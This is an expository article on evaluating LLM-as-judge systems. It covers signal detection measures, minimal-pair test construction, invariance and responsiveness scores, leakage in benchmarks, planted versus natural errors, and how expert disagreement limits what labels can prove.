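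The ladder used ten tasks with five requirements each. Each answer met all the requirements met by the answer one rung below it, plus one more, so the higher answer was always better on the checklist. The judges compared pairs of answers that differed by one to five requirements, and ties counted as misses. With a gap of one requirement, Llama chose the better answer 61% of the time, Qwen2.5-14B 100% and Qwen2.5-32B 94%. With a gap of five, all three scored 100%.

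By the 75% standard, both Qwen models could detect the smallest step on the ladder, so the ladder was too coarse to measure their thresholds. Llama's threshold was more than one requirement. The tasks were synthetic, though, and noticing that an answer omits something the task asked for is probably easier than noticing that a research plan uses its test images wrongly.

Usami and colleagues then gave Qwen2.5-32B a stricter prompt. The rate at which it wrongly preferred one of two equal answers fell from .258 to 0. But when one answer was better by a single requirement, the rate at which it chose that answer also fell, from .940 to .500, because it now called those pairs ties.

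The judge may have noticed the gap as well as before but demanded more evidence before naming a winner, or the strict prompt may have made it worse at noticing the gap. Either would produce ties. In a simple model, the judge registers an advantage for one answer, with noise of standard deviation 1, and names a winner only if the advantage exceeds a threshold. The results under the original prompt fit a threshold of 1.13 and an average advantage of 2.69 for the better answer. Under the strict prompt, the same advantage with a threshold of 2.69 would give the observed 50%. It would also give about one false preference in 120 trials, which is consistent with seeing none. But the results would also be compatible with an advantage and threshold both equal to 2.3, or both equal to 4, so the judge's resolution could have fallen, stayed the same or improved.

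The false-preference rate of zero gives no usable estimate, because z(0) is minus infinity. Usami and colleagues also ran the strict prompt only on gaps of zero, one and five requirements, too few to draw a psychometric function. They state that the experiment can't show that resolution stayed the same. Showing that would require testing both prompts on several gaps small enough to produce intermediate scores. It would also require a limit, fixed in advance, on how far the two curves could differ and still count as equal, because failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that they are equal.

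### The same test on 102 real prompts

Usami and colleagues' main study used prompts from RewardBench 2, a public test set that labels some answers as better than others. They took 17 prompts from each of six categories, including factuality, mathematics and safety. The judge compared the better answer to each prompt with an exact copy and with a worse answer of similar length. The neutral judging prompt asked for the better response and allowed a tie if the two were substantially equivalent. The strict judging prompt allowed a winner only if one response had a "material quality advantage".

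The first two models in the table took part in the original study, and the other two judged the same items later. Each judge made 204 comparisons per prompt between a better and a worse answer.

| Judge | Prompt | Winners picked between copies (of 102) | Correct | Tie | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0 | 168 | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0 | 120 | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 0 | 178 | 3 | 23 |
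| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 0 | 162 | 14 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8 | Neutral | 0 | 185 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen3.8 | Strict | 0 | 183 | 2 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Neutral | 2 | 182 | 12 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Strict | 0 | 177 | 15 | 12 |

In the original study, neither judge ever picked a winner between identical answers, whichever prompt it had. The test with copies therefore found no difference between the prompts, while the share of correct choices fell from .824 to .588 for Qwen2.5 and from .873 to .794 for Qwen3.6. A developer who checked only for false preferences would have had no reason to avoid the strict prompt. (Zero in 102 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.)

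The ties and errors hint at the cause. If a judge only needs more evidence to pick a winner, it should make fewer wrong choices as well as fewer right ones. Under the strict prompt, Qwen2.5 made fewer of both, and its accuracy when it picked a winner rose from 83% to 88%. Qwen3.6 made five more wrong choices, and its accuracy fell from 89% to 85%. Needing more evidence wouldn't by itself cause those extra errors, although five choices are too few to support a firm conclusion.

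The strict prompt made the two newer models only slightly worse, so its effect depends on the judge. A judge can also do well on average but poorly on one kind of comparison. On another 485 prompts, Qwen3.5-35B agreed with the labels in 80% of comparisons under the strict prompt, but in only 38% of those that tested whether an answer had followed precise instructions.

Usami and colleagues also found a way to be sure that two different answers were equally good, using small computer programs. They wrote 96 sets of programs, each with two correct versions written differently and one faulty version, and checked them on every input in a limited range. Three newer models called every equivalent pair a tie under both prompts, and Qwen3.8 still preferred the correct program to the faulty one at least 95% of the time. So a judge can avoid false preferences without losing sensitivity, at least on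 simple tasks with a definite answer.

### Do language models fit the theory?

Judges A and B had bell curves of equal width, and real observers often don't. Some weapons are easy to spot in an X-ray and others are hard, so bags with weapons produce a wider spread of evidence than harmless bags. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, asked 31 professional airport screeners to inspect 128 images, first as usual and then with a greater readiness to object. Their d′ fell, as though they had become worse at seeing weapons. A measure that allows for unequal widths stayed constant:

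d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

Here s is the width of the curve for harmless cases divided by the width for dangerous ones. Sterchi and colleagues used 0.6, which earlier studies had suggested. With that value, Judge A scores 1.63 and Judge B 1.27, so A is now clearly better. A overtakes B once the curve for flawed plans is about 8% wider than the curve for sound ones. Planted flaws surely vary in how obvious they are, so a small lead in d′ for the more cautious judge should be treated as weak evidence that it is better.

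Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, fitted the full theory to three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions rather than judging others' work. Cacioli used the probability each model gave its own answer as the evidence, and measured how well it separated right answers from wrong ones over 168,000 trials. The ratio s can be read from the slope of the ROC curve after converting both rates with z, and equal widths give a slope of 1. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, so the equal-variance assumption failed in every one. The slope was mostly between 0.5 and 0.65 for the two models trained to follow instructions, and around 0.8 for the one without that training.

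The main experiment varied temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Cacioli had predicted that temperature would move the criterion and leave sensitivity alone, but it changed both. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, the area under the ROC curve rose by 0.07 to 0.15, although the models had learned nothing and their accuracy fell. A higher temperature makes a model produce different answers, so the answers it is assessing change along with the criterion.

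A prompt that told the models to be conservative didn't move the criterion alone either. It shifted the criterion by at most 0.11 and lowered d_a by 0.11 to 0.25. This makes it more plausible that Usami and colleagues' strict prompt also affected what the judge could detect, though the models and the task were different. Dong and colleagues had more success adjusting a model's internal activations, which moved the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity. By Usami and colleagues' standard, that is encouraging but doesn't prove that sensitivity stayed the same.

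Even d_a can rank models differently from the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't assume bell curves. Cacioli reports that Mistral-7B separates right from wrong answers better than Llama-3-8B by d_a (1.97 against 1.39) but worse by area (0.713 against 0.773). Cacioli also warns that Mistral's d_a depends heavily on how the analysis groups the data. When the two measures disagree, the area is safer. Estimating either properly takes more than one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, so a tester should collect confidence ratings from the judge as well as verdicts.

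### What should the horizontal axis measure?

Psychologists who measure hearing can plot accuracy against decibels, but there is no comparable unit for the flaws that experts care about. Counting changed words doesn't provide one, because changing twenty words can ruin an experiment or merely tidy a sentence. Without a unit, it means little to say that one judge's just-noticeable difference is half the size of another's.

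Usami and colleagues measure the difference between answers by counting missing requirements. This guarantees the order of the answers, because the better one contains everything in the worse one and more. The steps between them may still be unequal. Leaving out the comparison method and leaving out the number of training runs each count as one, though an expert would care far more about the first. Counting also suits omissions better than mistakes. The leaky plan contains a step for choosing its settings, so it would pass a checklist that required only that such a step be present.

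Experts can instead rate how serious each flaw is. This measures the right thing, but people can't make very fine ratings. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) rated factual errors on a nine-level scale from 0 to 4, where the wrong year for a major event scored 2 and the wrong law in a legal answer scored 3. In a pilot study, human ratings reliably distinguished only six of the nine levels. The human rater seldom used most of the half-point levels, and the AI judges used them even less. A judge's threshold can't be more precise than the ratings that define it, and experts may disagree about those ratings. A serious flaw can also be hard to notice, so a judge's accuracy may not rise smoothly with severity.

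Graded degradation avoids human ratings by damaging good answers a little at a time. *BabelJudge* (2026) drops sentences from the end of an answer, shuffles sentences, alters numbers or removes names, with a setting for the amount of damage. The edits take little computation and work in many languages because the program relies only on spaces, punctuation, capital letters and digits. It therefore can't distinguish a page reference from a drug dose when it alters a number.

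Equal settings don't produce equal damage either. In *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection*, Hossain, Abdelfattah and colleagues (2026) added effects such as rain, fog and shadow to aerial photographs at three levels of severity. A small vision model traced the power lines in each photograph, and GPT-4o scored the tracing from 1 to 5. Rain lowered the average score by 0.47, 0.58 and 0.81 points as it grew heavier. Fog lowered it by about 3.1 points at every level, and shadow had slightly less effect at the highest level than at the lowest. The levels were settings in the image software, so they don't show how much worse the tracing had become. In fog, the vision model often found almost no lines, so more fog could hardly make the tracing worse.

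Another option is to compare the judge with people. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) estimates how widely a judge spreads answers along a scale of quality and divides this by the same measure for human raters, because the judge's spread is hard to interpret on its own. It also compares the overall distributions of the judge's and the raters' estimates. Neither comparison shows whether the judge and the raters rate the same answers highest.

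The most carefully built unit comes from Dong and colleagues. Their questions describe a physical problem, such as a very dry room, and ask whether a certain tool would help. A rule calculates how much closer the tool would bring the room to normal, on a scale from −3 to +3. In the 21 models with the clearest results, the answers depended mostly on the sign of this number and not on its size. None had a reliably higher yes-rate at +3 than at +1, and nine never reached 50% at any level. Because the responses changed in a step rather than gradually, better units would not give these models a meaningful just-noticeable difference.

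A tester can still compare two judges on the same ladder, even if its steps are uneven. If one judge reliably detects a gap of one requirement and the other needs a gap of three, the first has the finer resolution for that task. The numbers don't carry over to another ladder, because a gap of two requirements in a research plan has no equivalent in a legal brief. Some flaws can't be put on even a rough ladder, such as test-set tuning, which a plan either contains or doesn't. For such a flaw, the tester can report the hit rate, false-alarm rate and area under the ROC curve.

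## How do you build test pairs that differ only in what matters?

To measure a judge's hit rate or threshold, a tester needs answers whose flaws are known in advance. The most direct way to get them is to take a sound answer, add one flaw that matters and leave the rest unchanged. The two versions form a minimal pair, and if a judge consistently treats them differently, the added flaw is the reason.

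*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two answers that differ by one word. One correctly says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, while the other wrongly says quantum entanglement. A reward model (a judge trained to output a single number) gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave 4.66 to a longer version with the same mistake.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) adapted a method from software testing to language models. In its method, CheckList, some edits to the input should leave the model's output unchanged, and others should change it in a known direction. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) used both kinds of edit to test AI judges, which missed over half of the drops in quality on average. RM-Bench then added control over style.

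### Making a pair

The original can have weaknesses as long as the edited version shares them, because the label only records that the edited version is worse. To turn the careful plan into the leaky one, a tester would change only the sentence about choosing settings.

Whether a change matters depends on what the judge is assessing. Chen, Chen and colleagues point out in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that making a sentence more formal matters if the judge is checking tone, but not if it is checking for overstatement.

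Both answers in a pair should have the same length and style, or a judge that favors long answers will pass or fail because of length. The tester also needs control edits, which change the wording but shouldn't change the verdict. Without them, the tester can't tell a judge that spots flaws from one that reacts to every edit.

Control edits are harder to write than they look. Chen and colleagues asked a model to lengthen scientific sentences without changing their meaning, but it added phrases such as "as is often observed", which makes a claim that wasn't in the evidence. For 67% of the first 46 edits, most annotators thought the edit had changed how much the sentence claimed. Rewriting the instructions three times didn't fix this, but an automatic filter for a fixed list of such phrases reduced the figure to 11%. Even then, annotators couldn't agree whether "aerosols, the artificially designed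 particles" claims more than "aerosols". The researchers eventually dropped both kinds of lengthening edit.

The next step is to confirm that each edit had its intended effect. In formal mathematics, a program can do this. In *FormalRewardBench*, Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) made small edits, such as replacing one assumption with a similar one, to proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They kept a pair only if Lean accepted the original proof and rejected the edited one.

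Most fields have no such program and need people. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) used restaurant reviews that paid workers had edited to change the opinion of the food or the service. The researchers tested 529 edits, deliberately including all 89 in which other workers saw no change in the opinion. AI screening rejected 84% of these failed edits but also rejected half of the edits that had worked, partly because their wording was clumsy.

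An AI screener can also remove the items a test needs. In an early version of their test, Chen and colleagues kept an edit only if a model judged that it made the claim stronger. The model rejected all 12 edits that made a claim more confident, each time identifying the change but labeling it unimportant. A test built this way would contain only changes that models already rate as important.

### Invariance and responsiveness

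Chen and colleagues describe a judge with two numbers. Invariance, S, is the share of control edits after which the verdict stays the same. Responsiveness, R, is the share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes. If J(x) is the verdict on the original and J(x′) the verdict on the edited version, then:

S = P[J(x) = J(x′)], over edits that should not change the verdict

R = P[J(x) ≠ J(x′)], over edits that should change it

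A judge that accepts everything never changes its verdict, so it has an S of 1 and an R of 0. A judge that reversed its verdict after every edit would have an S of 0 and an R of 1. Both are useless despite a perfect score on one measure. Averaging the two measures doesn't help, because both judges then score 0.5. A good judge needs both S and R to be close to 1.

In signal detection terms, R is a hit rate and 1 − S is a false-alarm rate, so a judge can raise either R or S by lowering the other. The researchers therefore asked each judge for a grade, turned the grades into verdicts using cut-offs they set themselves, and compared judges only at cut-offs where S was at least 0.90.

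Two years before the newer study, Doddapaneni and colleagues tested both whether judges respond to edits that should change the score and whether they ignore edits that should not. Their 2,400 edited answers included 516 with edits meant to leave the score unchanged. The newer study wrongly presents responsiveness as untested. Its advance is to measure both abilities at a controlled cut-off, with people deciding which edits count.

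### Overstated claims, judged one at a time

The judges in Chen and colleagues' study assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. For example, a claim might say that a method "may improve forecasts in this basin". A scope edit makes the claim cover more cases, for instance by changing "this basin" to "all basins". A strength edit makes it more confident without changing which cases it covers, for instance by deleting "may". Three annotators labelled 478 pairs without knowing which sentence was the original. The final test had 246 meaningful edits and 96 controls, and most annotators judged that each one had the effect the researchers intended. One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked them and others acted as judges.

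Across seven judges and four subject areas, which the paper doesn't name, the judges on average kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the harmless edits (S = 0.945) but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim go too far (R = 0.319). Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most responsive judge (R = 0.561), and Llama 4 Scout was the least (R = 0.093).

Judges were better at noticing when an edit made a claim cover more cases (scope) than when it made the claim more confident (strength). They changed their verdicts after 38% of scope edits and 26% of strength edits, and all seven did better on scope, although one did so by only 0.003. However, judges responded to one kind of strength edit, removing the conditions under which a result held, more often than to two of the four kinds of scope edit. They noticed deleted hedges such as "may" least often (21%). The abstract also reports that telling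 a model to be accurate pushes scope and strength in opposite directions, but the researchers never ran that experiment.

Most of these judges were small, cheap models, so the averages are a poor guide to the best current ones. The S of 0.945 is also probably too high, because the controls no longer included the lengthening edits, and length is known to influence judges. Requiring an S of at least 0.90 doesn't make the judges directly comparable either. Haiku had an R of 0.561 and an S of 0.917, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an R of 0.408 and an S of 0.968. Treating R as a hit rate and 1 − S as a false-alarm rate gives a d′ of about 1.5 for Haiku and 1.6 for Flash-Lite, so Haiku's higher R may come entirely from a lower threshold for changing its verdicts.

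R also undercounts what a judge notices, because a verdict changes only when the grade crosses the cut-off. Suppose a judge gives a claim 9 out of 10 and its overstated version 7, and anything above 6 passes. The judge has noticed the overstatement, but the pair still counts as a miss. An average R of 0.319 therefore doesn't mean the judges overlooked 68% of the changes.

### Similar flaws, side by side

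Judges scored much higher in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* used 2,092 questions with known answers in medicine, law, mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge. GPT-4o wrote most of the correct answers out as short explanations and then produced a flawed counterpart to each. There were four types of flaw, with 523 pairs of each: an invented fact, a reversed logical relationship, a qualified statement made absolute (an overclaim), and a missing essential condition, such as a group of patients who should not take a drug. Seven judges saw both answers together, in both orders, and picked the better one.

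Most judges scored above 90% on most types of error, which left little room to compare them, so the researchers made two harder subsets. One contains the 245 pairs that at least one of the seven judges got wrong. For the other, Gemini 2.5 Pro rebuilt 139 pairs without reference to the judges' mistakes. It added a minor flaw to the sound answer and one or two correct statements to the flawed answer.

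The table shows the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best judge overall on all three sets. Random guessing scores 50%, and a dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Type of error | All pairs | Pairs a judge got wrong | Rebuilt pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | 97% | 92.4% | 80.8% |
| Reversed logic | 99% | 86.7% | – |
| Overclaim | 99% | 89.5% | – |
| Omission | 86% | 59.2% | 36.7% |
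| Overall | 97% | 89.7% | 76.3% |

Sonnet was weak at judging omissions. On the pairs that a judge had got wrong, it ranked sixth of seven in this category, 11 points behind the smaller Haiku 4.5. On the rebuilt pairs, its lead over Haiku was too small to be reliable, and GPT-4o-mini, the worst judge overall, scored 51.7% to Sonnet's 36.7%. To catch an omission, a judge has to know what should be there, because there is no wrong sentence to object to.

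Length may explain part of this. Deleting a condition tends to shorten an answer, so a judge that preferred longer answers would do well on omissions. GPT-4o-mini was easily misled by padding, and it got 95% of omissions right on the full set. But it also beat Sonnet on the rebuilt pairs, where the flawed answers had gained text, so length can't explain all of it.

The omission scores on the rebuilt pairs call for caution. There were only 30 such pairs, and five of the seven judges scored below 40% on them, which is worse than guessing. The extra correct statements may have led the judges to prefer the flawed answers, or may have made some of those answers the better ones. Li and colleagues don't report having people check whether the flawed answers were still worse.

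### Why the two studies look so different

Both studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5. It got 99% of the overclaim pairs right on Li and colleagues' full set, where GPT-4o had removed hedges and made qualified statements absolute. When Chen and colleagues made similar changes to single sentences, Haiku changed its verdict only half the time.

Part of the gap comes from how the two scores are calculated. A judge that detects nothing still gets 50% when it has to choose between two answers, but its R is close to zero if its S is high. The average judge in the single-sentence study had a hit rate of 0.319 and a false-alarm rate of 0.055, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. The formula for choosing between two answers converts this to an accuracy of 79%. The conversion is rough because a changed verdict isn't quite the same as a flagged flaw, but it shows that an R of 0.319 and a pairwise score of 79% could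 reflect the same ability.

Showing both versions also makes the task easier. A judge that reads only "the method improves forecasts" has to work out that the evidence supports only "may improve". If it also sees the hedged version, the missing "may" is easy to spot. Judges seem to benefit from comparison even when the answers aren't minimal pairs. In *MENLO* (2025), which tested how well models assess whether a response sounds native in 47 languages, grading two responses together improved accuracy on preferences by up to 18% compared with grading each alone.

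Comparison doesn't always have the advantage. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) found that, on three data sets, scoring texts one at a time was at least as reliable as comparing them. The researchers first gave the models five graded examples, then averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the model's probability for it. This gives much finer scores than a single whole number. The format can also change how judges rank. On Ulusan and colleagues' flawed proofs, Gemini 2.5 Flash came fourth when it scored proofs separately and seventeenth when it compared them and had to be right in both orders.

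As with research plans, testing judges on one answer at a time is closer to most real oversight. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists reward modelling, grading against a rubric and feedback to students as uses that depend on scoring single answers. Some jobs, including best-of-n selection, involve comparison, but a model has usually written each answer from scratch, so the answers differ in dozens of ways. Li and colleagues' scores are therefore best read as an optimistic estimate of how judges would do on the same flaws in practice, since seeing the paired answers side by side makes the difference easier to find.

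A tester can keep the main benefit of minimal pairs without giving the judge extra help by showing it the two versions separately. *EngTrace* (2025) planted errors in single steps of engineering solutions and showed judges the flawed step and the untouched step in separate prompts. A judge got credit only if it flagged the flawed step and not the other. The four judges flagged at most about a third of the conceptual errors and raised no false alarms.

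Pairs are also useful in training. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) trained a judge that evaluates one item at a time, using both single items and comparisons between those items and edited versions of them. The judge's F1 score on single items, which reflects both missed flaws and false alarms, rose by 2.5 points to 90.4.

### Clues that give the answer away

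A judge can pass a test without understanding the flaws if something else marks the flawed answers. Chen and colleagues looked for such clues in five public test sets by training simple programs to predict the labels from surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. On the four sets that contain pairs, the programs matched 55% to 67% of the labels, compared with 50% for guessing.

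The highest figure, 67.4%, was for the human votes in MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B's 84% agreement with those votes is less impressive when a program gets 67% without following either answer's argument. People may prefer answers of a certain length, so the votes may not be faulty, but a test of whether judges notice flaws shouldn't reward that preference.

Roughly matching lengths doesn't solve the problem. RewardBench, another public test set, limits the length of the better answers to counter the usual preference for long ones, but it overcorrects, so choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time.

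RM-Bench had the smallest leak, at 54.7%. Liu and colleagues wrote each correct and each incorrect answer in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting) and compared every version of the correct answer with every version of the incorrect one. Style therefore favours the correct answer in some comparisons and the incorrect one in others. The design also measures how far style misleads a judge. When the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style, one of the leading reward models of 2024 was right only 46.6% of the time.

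Before using a new set of pairs, a tester can easily check it for leaks by running a program of this kind on it. The check finds only clues that the program can use, so a score near 50% doesn't prove that the pairs have no leaks.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Real mistakes may be harder to catch than planted ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that uses fixed rules and a judge model to withhold doubtful answers produced by a model that queries databases. When the researchers planted errors of the kinds the judge was meant to catch, the system withheld 70% to 90% of the answers, compared with 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced by itself. The figures for planted errors were inflated because the system had already been withholding more than a third of the same answers before the errors were added. But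 among answers it had previously let through, it still caught at least 70% of each kind of planted error.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports the same pattern in peer review. Every AI review system it tested did worse on real mistakes in papers than on contradictions that a language model had inserted. The inserted text may have read unnaturally, which would have made it easier to find.

Wording is unlikely to be the only reason. A planted error comes from a list that someone thought up, and the system's checks often come from a similar list. A natural error comes from a misunderstanding that the judge model may share. A model that has learned a wrong formula will use it in its own answers and approve it in someone else's. So a high score on planted errors shows that a judge can recognise a kind of flaw in isolation, but it is weak evidence of what share of real flaws the judge would catch.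 Testers can also report results on a smaller set of natural errors, though that set is also biased, because it includes only mistakes that somebody eventually found.

### Who wrote the errors?

Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed answers for 200 of their questions, using the same instructions that GPT-4o had received. GPT-4o rated the two sets of errors as almost equally subtle, but the judges' scores fell by an average of 17.8 points on Claude's errors, and by as much as 40 points on invented facts. A score of 95% on planted errors therefore depends on the model that planted them, and an AI rating of subtlety doesn't correct for this.

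The judges' ranking was more consistent. It was identical for invented facts and similar for reversed logic and overclaims. For omissions, the two rankings had little in common, although Sonnet was again last and GPT-4o-mini tied for first.

A model might also find its own errors easier or harder to spot. GPT-4o wrote the original errors but gained no obvious advantage, coming sixth of seven overall. When Sonnet wrote them, its score on invented facts fell less than any other judge's, but it was also the strongest judge, so either familiarity or skill could explain the result. The same doubt applies to Ulusan and colleagues' results, in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the flawed proofs and then came first at judging them. Using several models to write the errors, and reporting the results for each, would show whether judges do better or worse on their own errors.

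### Choosing the hard pairs

When judges score close to 100%, keeping only the pairs that some of them got wrong lowers every score, even if those pairs are no harder than the rest. Suppose that seven judges each make random, independent errors on 5% of pairs. At least one judge will fail on 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%, of the pairs. On those pairs, each judge's accuracy is 1 − 0.05/0.30, or about 83%. Selection alone lowers the scores by 12 points, and adding an eighth judge would change them again.

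Sonnet's 59.2% on omissions comes from a subset chosen in this way, so it doesn't estimate how often Sonnet misses omissions in general. The filter also used only the judges' verdicts when the correct answer came first, so it left out pairs that they got wrong only in the other order. On all 523 omission pairs, Sonnet's 14% error rate amounts to about 146 wrong verdicts over the two orders, and only about 32 of those are in the subset.

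Selecting pairs that judges get wrong also collects mislabelled pairs, because a judge that is right about a mislabelled pair is scored as wrong. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models found easy, then asked people with graduate training in machine learning to review a sample of the planted flaws. The reviewers confirmed 93% of the flaws that at least two of the three strongest models had caught, but only 66% of those that all three had missed.

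## What can expert labels prove when experts disagree?

Reviewers checked the flaws that Ebadian and colleagues had planted and rejected a third of those that the three strongest models had all missed. Either the reviewers were right and the test had penalised the models for correct verdicts, or they were wrong and the models had overlooked real flaws. Other reviewers might have decided differently, so a score against expert labels is hard to interpret without knowing how much experts agree and why they disagree.

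### Agreement and luck

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items that two people label the same way. Some of that agreement is luck, and how much depends on how common each label is. Suppose two experts each catch 90% of flawed plans and wrongly object to 10% of sound ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. The table shows what to expect from them on 1,000 plans.

| | 500 plans flawed | 50 plans flawed |
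|---|---|---|
| Both object | 410 | 50 |
| Both accept | 410 | 770 |
| They disagree | 180 | 180 |
| Percent agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Agreement expected from luck | 50% | 76% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.25 |

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond luck the two experts achieve:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. When half the plans are flawed, each expert objects to half of them. Two people objecting at random at that rate would agree 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of the time, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. When only 50 plans are flawed, each expert objects to 14%. Chance agreement is then 0.14² + 0.86², or 76%, and kappa falls to (0.82 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.25.

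The experts are equally skilled in both columns, but kappa is lower when flaws are rare. The lower kappa reflects a real problem, because 95 of each expert's 140 objections are then false alarms. Since kappa depends on how common flaws are as well as on the experts' skill, kappas from two studies aren't comparable unless flaws are about equally common in both.

Krippendorff's alpha works with more than two raters, missing labels and rating scales. It is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. On a five-point scale, it can count a 1 against a 5 as a bigger disagreement than a 1 against a 2. For two raters and unordered labels, it is nearly the same as kappa.

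Norman and colleagues want developers to report kappa or alpha as a judge's headline figure. On MT-Bench, their best judge by kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 84.9% of the human labels but had a kappa of only 0.51. Chance agreement, which they give as the reason for the gap, can explain only part of it. If the three labels (first answer, second answer, tie) were equally common, chance would produce agreement on a third of verdicts, and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The rest probably comes from ties, because the percentage excludes pairs that people called ties and the kappa seems to include them.

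### Where pathologists disagree

Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, measured disagreement on a fine distinction with serious consequences. They recruited 115 practising pathologists in eight US states, who each read 60 slides, one per case, from a pool of 240. The diagnoses fell into four categories: benign, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer.

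To set the reference diagnoses, three leading breast pathologists read all 240 slides separately and then settled their differences in meetings. The last column of the table shows how often their first readings matched the diagnosis they agreed on.

| Reference diagnosis | Participants agreed | Less serious diagnosis | More serious diagnosis | Panel's first readings agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
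| Benign | 87% | – | 13% | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 35% | 17% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 13% | 3% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 4% | – | 97% |

The participants matched the reference on 75.3% of 6,900 readings (kappa 0.66). In 83% of the 1,706 mismatches, they confused atypia with the category just below or just above it. If scored only on whether a slide showed invasive cancer, the same readings would have matched the reference 98.4% of the time. *Lost in digitization*, a review of digital pathology, describes another breast study with the same pattern, in which agreement was 94% for invasive cancer and 37% for atypia.

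A test of resolution needs cases like atypia, which have the least dependable labels. Atypia makes up 4% to 10% of biopsies in ordinary practice, but the researchers raised it to 30% of the study's slides to have enough cases to measure it well. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US health agency, cautions that choosing difficult specimens may have exaggerated the error rate. The participants also saw one slide per case and couldn't ask a colleague, though they could at work.

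The reference diagnoses can also be wrong. Elmore and colleagues say there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patient outcomes better than the participants' do. On 17 slides where the panel had initially been split, its final diagnosis differed from the participants' most common one. Using the participants' diagnosis as the reference for those slides barely changed the results.

### Is expert agreement a ceiling?

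People often say that a judge can't agree with experts more often than the experts agree with one another. On this view, if two experts agree on 75% of plans, no one can measure improvement in a judge beyond 75% agreement with them.

Simple arithmetic shows otherwise. Suppose that each plan is either sound or flawed, and that each expert is right 85% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

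0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5%

A judge that is right 90% of the time, also with unrelated mistakes, agrees with one expert more often than that:

0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78%

If an expert is right 85% of the time, a perfect judge would agree with that expert 85% of the time. The expert's accuracy therefore limits the judge's agreement with that expert, and this limit is higher than the agreement between experts. The majority vote of three such experts is right 93.9% of the time, so a perfect judge would agree with it 93.9% of the time, and a judge that is right 90% of the time would agree with it 85.1% of the time.

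In practice, some AI judges have slightly exceeded the supposed ceiling set by agreement between people. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) had three people and 54 models compare 1,994 answers with reference answers. The average kappa between two people was 0.801. Five models had a higher average kappa with the people, the highest being 0.813. Han and colleagues point out that unusually high agreement might come from oversimplifying hard cases rather than from greater reliability.

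The arithmetic depends on the mistakes being unrelated. Suppose instead that 10% of the plans have a flaw that no expert recognises. On the remaining plans, the experts' mistakes are unrelated and each expert is right 94.4% of the time, so each is still right on 85% of all plans. Two experts now agree on 90.6% of plans. A researcher who assumed that all mistakes were unrelated would conclude that each expert was right 95% of the time.

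A judge that lacks this blind spot and is right on 90% of plans of either kind agrees with each expert only 78% of the time. A judge that behaves exactly like another expert, with the same blind spot, agrees 90.6% of the time but is right only 85% of the time, so ranking the two by agreement puts the worse judge first. A bigger panel wouldn't help, because every member votes the wrong way on the same plans. AI judges could easily pick up a field's blind spots, since they learn largely from what people have written.

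Agreement between experts does not by itself prove that they are accurate or set an upper limit on how accurate an AI judge can be. Either conclusion also requires some evidence about whether the experts make the same mistakes. Comparing their labels with a set of flaws that someone planted or later confirmed by experiment can provide that evidence.

### Mistakes and open questions

Experts can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose a plan calls for three training runs to check that the result isn't a fluke. One researcher may think three runs are enough, another may want five, and a third may find either view reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy, where more than one label is defensible, in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.

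In most studies, raters must pick one label, which hides the reason they disagree. For example, 60% of experts might object to a plan that the other 40% and an AI judge accept. If the 40% missed a flaw, the judge is wrong. If the two groups hold different standards, the judge sides with the minority. If all the experts find both verdicts defensible and choose almost at random, the judge has made no error.

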